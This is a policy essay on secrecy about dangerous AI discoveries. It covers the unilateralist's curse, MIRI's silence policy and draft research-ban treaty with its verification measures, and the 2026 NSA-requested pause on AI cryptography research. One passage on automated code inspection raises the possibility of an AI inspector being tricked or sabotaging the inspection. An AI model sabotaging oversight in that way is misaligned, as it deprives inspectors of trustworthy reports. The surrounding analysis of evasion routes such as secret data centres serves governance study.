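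Secrecy weakened the argument among insiders too. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, never knew how many atomic bombs his country had, according to The New York Review of Books. So he could not check the committee's claim that the existing stock was enough. People who want their own side to stop often need support from outside the project, but secrecy let the committee appeal only to insiders, many of whom wanted the bomb.

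### One mistaken group is enough

Joliot-Curie's decision overrode everyone else's because one publication was enough to end the secret. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning groups have made the same discovery and any of them can publish it, each weighs the benefits against the harm. Some will be too optimistic, and the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

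If each of *N* groups independently misjudges and publishes with probability *p*, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With *p* at 5%, this is 10% for two groups and 64% for twenty. The result is the same for twenty developers who each have a 5% chance of going ahead without safeguards, but here no group is reckless or selfish.

Groups that talk to one another can do better, partly because disagreement from other groups is evidence that a group's own judgement is wrong. A group working alone can't tell whether the others are silent because they judged the discovery dangerous or because they haven't made it. Suppose a group initially thinks publication has a 50% chance of being harmful, and every group judges such questions correctly 95% of the time. Its own analysis favours publishing, but two other groups that have studied the same discovery disagree. One of their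 opinions cancels out its own, and the other raises the chance of harm to 95%. The group should hold back even if it can't find a mistake in its own analysis.

The groups can also agree to publish only if several of them are in favour. With twenty groups that each misjudge 5% of the time, this greatly reduces the chance of publishing by mistake.

| Groups that must favour publishing | Chance of publishing a harmful discovery |
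|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |

An overly strict rule blocks too many harmless discoveries. If all twenty must agree to publish, and each wrongly objects to a harmless discovery 5% of the time, they will block 64% of harmless discoveries. Conjecture's rule that any member of a project can block publication carries some of this risk.

These figures depend on the groups making independent mistakes. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and the French physicists all thought a bomb was remote, in part because nobody had seriously considered separating the rare kind of uranium that makes one practical. More discussion between them might only have strengthened this shared error. A voting rule would not have stopped the Berkeley physicists either, because they did not know their paper was dangerous and so had no reason to ask for a vote.

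Consultation can also spread the secret. A laboratory that asks nineteen others whether a training method is too dangerous to publish has to describe the method to the people best able to use it. Any of them could then use it in a model without publishing it. An intermediary that did not build AI could collect opinions from those who had already made the discovery, but it would gradually learn every laboratory's secrets.

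### MIRI's policy of silence

A single organisation can at least avoid publishing by mistake. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal unless its staff explicitly chose to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The policy withheld results even from safety researchers elsewhere who shared MIRI's aims.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to make AI pursue the aims people intend. Nate Soares, who set out the policy, argued that nobody could predict whether an insight from this work would also make AI more capable. Some insights might resemble interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and so makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster. Those would be safe to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering methods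 that can. Publishing an insight like that could help competitors years later.

MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its own work. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Compartmentalization had the opposite effect on many Manhattan Project scientists because it kept colleagues apart, whereas MIRI's policy kept information from outsiders. MIRI staff also spent less time explaining half-formed ideas to people unlikely to use them.

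Soares expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism and show donors what they were paying for. It would lose chances to work with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. The longer it withheld a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to waste effort rediscovering it.

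In December 2020 MIRI announced that the new line of research had largely failed. The failure doesn't show that the policy was a mistake, since ambitious research often fails when done openly too, but the policy gave outside critics little chance to point out errors earlier. By 2023 Soares was proposing his pledge, which would have let organisations share sensitive findings with each other.

### A treaty against research

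MIRI later proposed restrictions much broader than its own silence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for MIRI's technical governance team. The United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, possibly for decades. The treaty would bar a laboratory that found a better training method from using it as well as from publishing it. Because governments would order the halt, competition law would not prevent it.

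The draft first limits computing power. It prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to inspectors.

Better methods would undermine these limits. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If methods keep improving threefold a year, after two years of progress the same cluster could match that result in under three months. Methods can also improve suddenly, as they did with the transformer. Some of the pacing measures that companies proposed in 2026 would let laboratories keep looking for such methods while they waited.

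The draft therefore bans or controls four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the computing power it needs
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the limits on computing power
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips

People could still run existing models and develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Governments could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research.

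#### Who keeps the list

A new international body would keep the list through a Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country. The division would sort restricted research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. It could also change the categories as the field changed. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would sit above the division.

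Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be narrow. Yet they write in their commentary that the prohibition would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which is a large part of machine learning. The division would struggle to separate permitted from prohibited research, as Congress did with nuclear science in 1946, and safety research would be especially difficult. For example, a successor to reinforcement learning from human feedback might well be prohibited because it makes models more useful.

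#### How inspectors would check

Only a few thousand people work as technical staff at the leading AI companies. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview such researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If the Executive Council agreed to inspect a suspected site, the host country would have to open it to inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council would decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

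Scher (2026) catalogues 28 possible measures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Even a small secret data centre could be useful for banned research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so researchers could make many banned discoveries on hardware they were allowed to own.

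A method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so its discoverers would eventually need more chips to test it at scale. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method in such a run would suggest that somebody had done banned research. This check would not catch a country that had built a large data centre in secret.

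Making the research illegal would also discourage most people from doing it. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to 1% to 10% of its earlier level. If progress is proportional to effort, the field would need 10 to 100 years to make what used to be one year's progress. That reasoning weakens as AI takes over the research, because a secret project would then need chips but few experts.

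As Scher acknowledges, governments could also use interviews, searches and software that monitors researchers as tools of political repression. They could suppress legitimate research by calling it a danger to the treaty.

#### Whether the list-keeper could race

Officials must learn something about a method to decide whether it is too powerful. The draft treaty requires each country to set up a secure channel for people to report banned discoveries they make by accident, and to share the reports with the Research Controls division. After some years, the division could hold the world's best collection of untried ways to speed up AI. The draft also requires the international body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so the two countries best able to use the collection would already have all of it if the treaty collapsed.

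How much the list-keeper learns depends on how it checks.

| Method of checking | What the list-keeper learns |
|---|---|
| Comparing training runs with a list of approved methods | Whether a run uses something new |
| Automated review of a laboratory's code | Whether the code breaks the rules |
| Reviewing research plans in advance | What researchers hope to find |
| Placing auditors in a laboratory | Whatever the auditors see and remember |
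| Collecting reports of accidental discoveries | The discoveries themselves |

An approved list is safer than a list of banned methods because it can consist entirely of methods already known when the treaty began, so someone who steals it gains little. Inspectors would only have to check whether a method was on the list, not judge how good it was.

Software could do much of the checking. Scher suggests having an AI system read a laboratory's code and report to human inspectors only whether it contains restricted research. Someone would still have to make sure that the system saw all the code, that the laboratory had not tricked it, and that the system was not sabotaging the inspection. The laboratory would also have to trust that the software kept no copy of its code.

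Accidental discoveries are harder to protect. The home country could keep the details and tell the division only what kind of discovery it was, but a suspicious rival would want to know what the home country was withholding. This is why the draft gives Washington and Beijing every report in full, since neither would trust an international body that could hold back evidence of cheating. Because both would receive the same reports, neither would gain an advantage over the other, but every other member would give its discoveries to the two strongest competitors.

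While the treaty lasted, neither country could do much with the collection without chips that inspectors were not watching. Monitoring chips would therefore restrain whoever held the collection more than any promise of confidentiality. A country that withdrew would keep both its chips and its copy of the collection. If the methods in it were worth two years of progress, that country could reach a given result with only a ninth of the computing power it would need without them.

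## The encryption weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, according to press reports, the US government persuaded leading laboratories, without a treaty or a new law, to stop a line of AI research on cryptography. Cryptography is the mathematics that banks, websites and messaging services use to scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it. AI models had found weaknesses in some of that mathematics, and officials feared that hostile states would learn to exploit them.

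### How the findings came out

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began talking to officials in the summer. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

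Anthropic has held back its AI-powered cryptography research since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Reuters' sources say all three companies paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied.

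On 30 November Anthropic published separate theoretical work on two of the post-quantum standards, new encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had already shown this work to the government and to a new review group of outside cryptographers, who found no practical threat to encryption in use. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how the group's mere appearance fed rumours of a catastrophe.

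On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices issued a joint statement about the unpublished findings. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA also urged the owners of classified and military systems to move to the post-quantum standards faster. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the move the same day.

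On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own joint statement. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. Nobody has officially named the affected standards or revealed how serious the weaknesses are, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

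### The rules under discussion

The next day Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the NSA was considering three kinds of rule. Workers in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography research. The NSA would be the first to see any significant code-breaking discovery. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening such safeguards on both their internal and commercial models.

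The NSA has shared its proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the government intends them as formal requirements, who would impose or enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The number of people affected would depend on what officials count as sensitive. A rule about new attacks on encryption in use would affect few people, but one about the underlying mathematics could affect researchers who have never worked on encryption.

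A clearance requirement would also need a legal basis, because the executive order on classification does not normally cover what a company finds in research it funds itself. According to Faisal's summary, the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted the companies to confine further research to a small team that worked closely with the agency. If the government paid for or directed that team, officials would have a better claim to classify its results.

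These would be the strictest US limits on cryptography since the disputes of the 1990s, and they would affect foreigners most. American AI companies employ experts from many countries and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to American staff. One of Geo News's unnamed sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if officials classified it.

The NSA may already have more influence than the proposals suggest. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This goes beyond the voluntary White House review described earlier. VandeHei could not find out why officials keep it quiet.

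### Keeping the secret until systems change

An encryption weakness suits classification better than most AI discoveries do. The main danger is that a spy or criminal will use it to read or forge other people's messages. The post-quantum standards offer a defence because they rely on different mathematics, so officials can warn people to change their systems without explaining the weakness. Robert Oppenheimer's committee proposed a similar warning about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but the committee had no defence to offer.

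The secret also loses much of its value once systems have migrated. Many will take years to do so, as the deadlines in a presidential order of June 2026 show (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

| Who or what must migrate | Target | Time from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| High-value and high-impact systems, for exchanging keys | 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
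| High-value and high-impact systems, for digital signatures | 2031 | 4 to 5 years |
| All federal agencies | 2035 | 8 to 9 years |

British and American authorities both aim to upgrade by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The US standards institute, NIST, has promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods.

Migration protects new messages but not those that adversaries have already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. If an agency sends a message in 2030, just before it migrates, and the contents must stay private for ten years, the weakness that would expose the message has to stay secret until 2040. Most commercial data will need this protection for much less time, but diplomatic cables or medical records could need it for decades.

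Silence also makes the migration harder to manage. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) says he understands that the experts who know the details have sworn secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak. An engineer who doesn't know which systems are most exposed has to either guess which to replace first or replace everything in a hurry. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade would cause outages and waste money. Investors had to guess too, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value, according to Wheatley (2026) in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

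Officials could reduce these problems without publishing the weaknesses by telling more engineers which systems to replace first. The NSA did this when it gave operators of sensitive government networks a list of encryption methods to remove. The agency didn't say whether anyone had weakened those methods, but outside experts immediately studied the list for clues. More precise advice helps engineers migrate, but it also makes it easier for outsiders to guess the weaknesses.

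### Discoveries that others can repeat

The Manhattan Project could hide plant designs that took years of work and large factories to reproduce. But two competing AI companies separately found encryption weaknesses within a few months. They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, the discovery was fairly easy to repeat, and if not, there may be many more to find.

Someone who saw both sets of findings could estimate how many weaknesses there were in all. Suppose each company found four weaknesses, and two of them were the same. OpenAI's search would have found half of Anthropic's discoveries, so it might have found about half of all the weaknesses. That would mean about eight in total, two of them still unknown to both companies. The estimate assumes that the searches were independent and that every weakness was equally easy to find. If both companies looked in the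 same places, their findings would overlap more, and the true total would be higher than the estimate.

Neither company can make the estimate alone, which is a good reason to report findings to a single office. But that office need not be the NSA, which might want to keep a weakness open to spy on others. Wheatley quotes Soghoian telling Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The government has a process for weighing secrecy against disclosure when it learns of security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA knew of these weaknesses before the companies did.

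Foreign laboratories present a larger problem. Soghoian says in the Geo News report that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If the American models that made the discoveries existed by September, a laboratory 90 days behind would have comparable models by December, before Anthropic and OpenAI had replaced their own encryption.

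He may be right over several years, but having a comparable model isn't enough to find a weakness. Its owners also have to choose the right problem and use enough computing power on it, and a general estimate of China's lag is weak evidence of whether they will do either. They knew from the public warnings that there was something to find, but the companies withheld their methods and dates, which made it harder for others to judge where to look or how close they were. Secrecy also works better against a criminal group with few chips than against a foreign state, and stopping criminals is worthwhile even if secrecy does not stop China.

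### Whether the finders should stop looking

In a podcast published on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called cryptography a huge national security issue and said he expected officials to set "the rules of engagement", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*. He said the government was right to decide that it should choose "who sees what, when".

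Altman expects many models around the world to become good enough at mathematics to find serious flaws, and he did not claim that the secret would last. He argues that somebody has to decide the order in which people learn about a flaw, verify the replacement and install it. A company that finds a weakness knows little about which military systems depend on the affected encryption, or which hospitals will need the most time to replace it.

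The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award, accepts close coordination over what to disclose but opposes slowing discovery. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries, because nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest also think people should trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it.

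The two positions are compatible if the government controls disclosure while the companies keep searching. OpenAI seems to want roughly this arrangement. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser and pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", which Johnson reads as a protest against research limits.

The NSA's request went further than the Manhattan Project's secrecy rules because it asked the companies to stop looking for weaknesses. One argument for stopping would not have applied to the bomb. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal any weaknesses the companies find. If officials already know that systems must move to new encryption, finding another weakness in the old encryption may do little for defence while giving thieves more to steal.

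That argument does not cover research on the new standards. Anthropic's published work from November tested the mathematics behind two of them, and although it revealed no practical threat, a later test might. If the pause also stops such tests, governments and companies will spend years moving to systems that the best AI models have not fully examined. A small team under NSA supervision could continue the tests, but with fewer people to check its results. According to Faisal's account of the New York Times report, the agency has also spent months running its own AI stress tests on cryptographic standards, so some of the search has continued inside the government.

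One of Reuters' sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, compared with China's 90-day lag. But only the company's cryptography research stopped. Its models presumably kept improving, and a stronger model may make up for the lost work quickly, so the pause does not mean that Anthropic has lost two thirds of its lead. The delay is more serious for defenders, who have had nearly two months less warning of any weakness the research would have found.

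### If the discovery were a cheaper way to train models

Suppose instead that the two companies had each found a training method that doubles effective compute, and that the NSA proposed the same rules.

A first look would reveal the training method to a government that wants to advance AI. In the joint statement of 2 December, the NSA and its partners committed the administration to continued American leadership in AI. Days later Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, called cooperation with the companies essential to "America's commercial leadership" as well as national security, according to VandeHei. The NSA could also exploit an encryption weakness, but it would lose much of that advantage as its targets switched to new encryption. No such switch can protect against a training method, which stays useful until someone finds a better one, and no deadline makes it safe to release.

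A government that wanted restraint could make better use of a first look. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. With the new method, a run at that limit would achieve what used to take 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Officials would have to halve the limit to keep its effect, which they could do only if they knew about the method. But none of the rules attributed to the NSA limits how much computing power a company may use for training.

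Clearances would keep the cheaper training method from a Chinese laboratory, and perhaps from the British employee who discovered it, but they would not stop cleared Americans from using it. An AI company has little reason to misuse what its cleared researchers learn about an encryption weakness, because that knowledge can't help it build a better model, whereas it has strong reason to use a cheaper training method. If the government formed a joint team from several companies, as it could for cryptography, each member might take the method back to their employer. A rival that had not found the method would then catch up faster, without any leak to an unauthorised person.

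Limits on customers would achieve even less. They might stop outsiders from using commercial models to look for better training methods, but the laboratories could still do the same work with stronger unreleased models.

The effect of a pause would depend on whether it banned using the method or only searching for new ones. At the growth rates used earlier, better methods multiply effective compute by three each year, or by about 1.2 in two months. A laboratory that stopped searching for new methods for two months but kept adding chips would lose a little under a month of progress. It would gain about three months by using the method it had already found, so it could obey the pause and still end up more than two months ahead of where it would have been if it had found nothing and never paused.

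A pause that also banned the method from training runs would remove that gain, but companies would resist it much more strongly because training better models is their main business and cryptography is a sideline. Their willingness to stop cryptography work is therefore weak evidence that they would stop using the method in training.

The government would also have to refrain from using the method itself. If it continued the work alone, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with gas centrifuges, it would hold back the companies but still use the method to build more capable AI.
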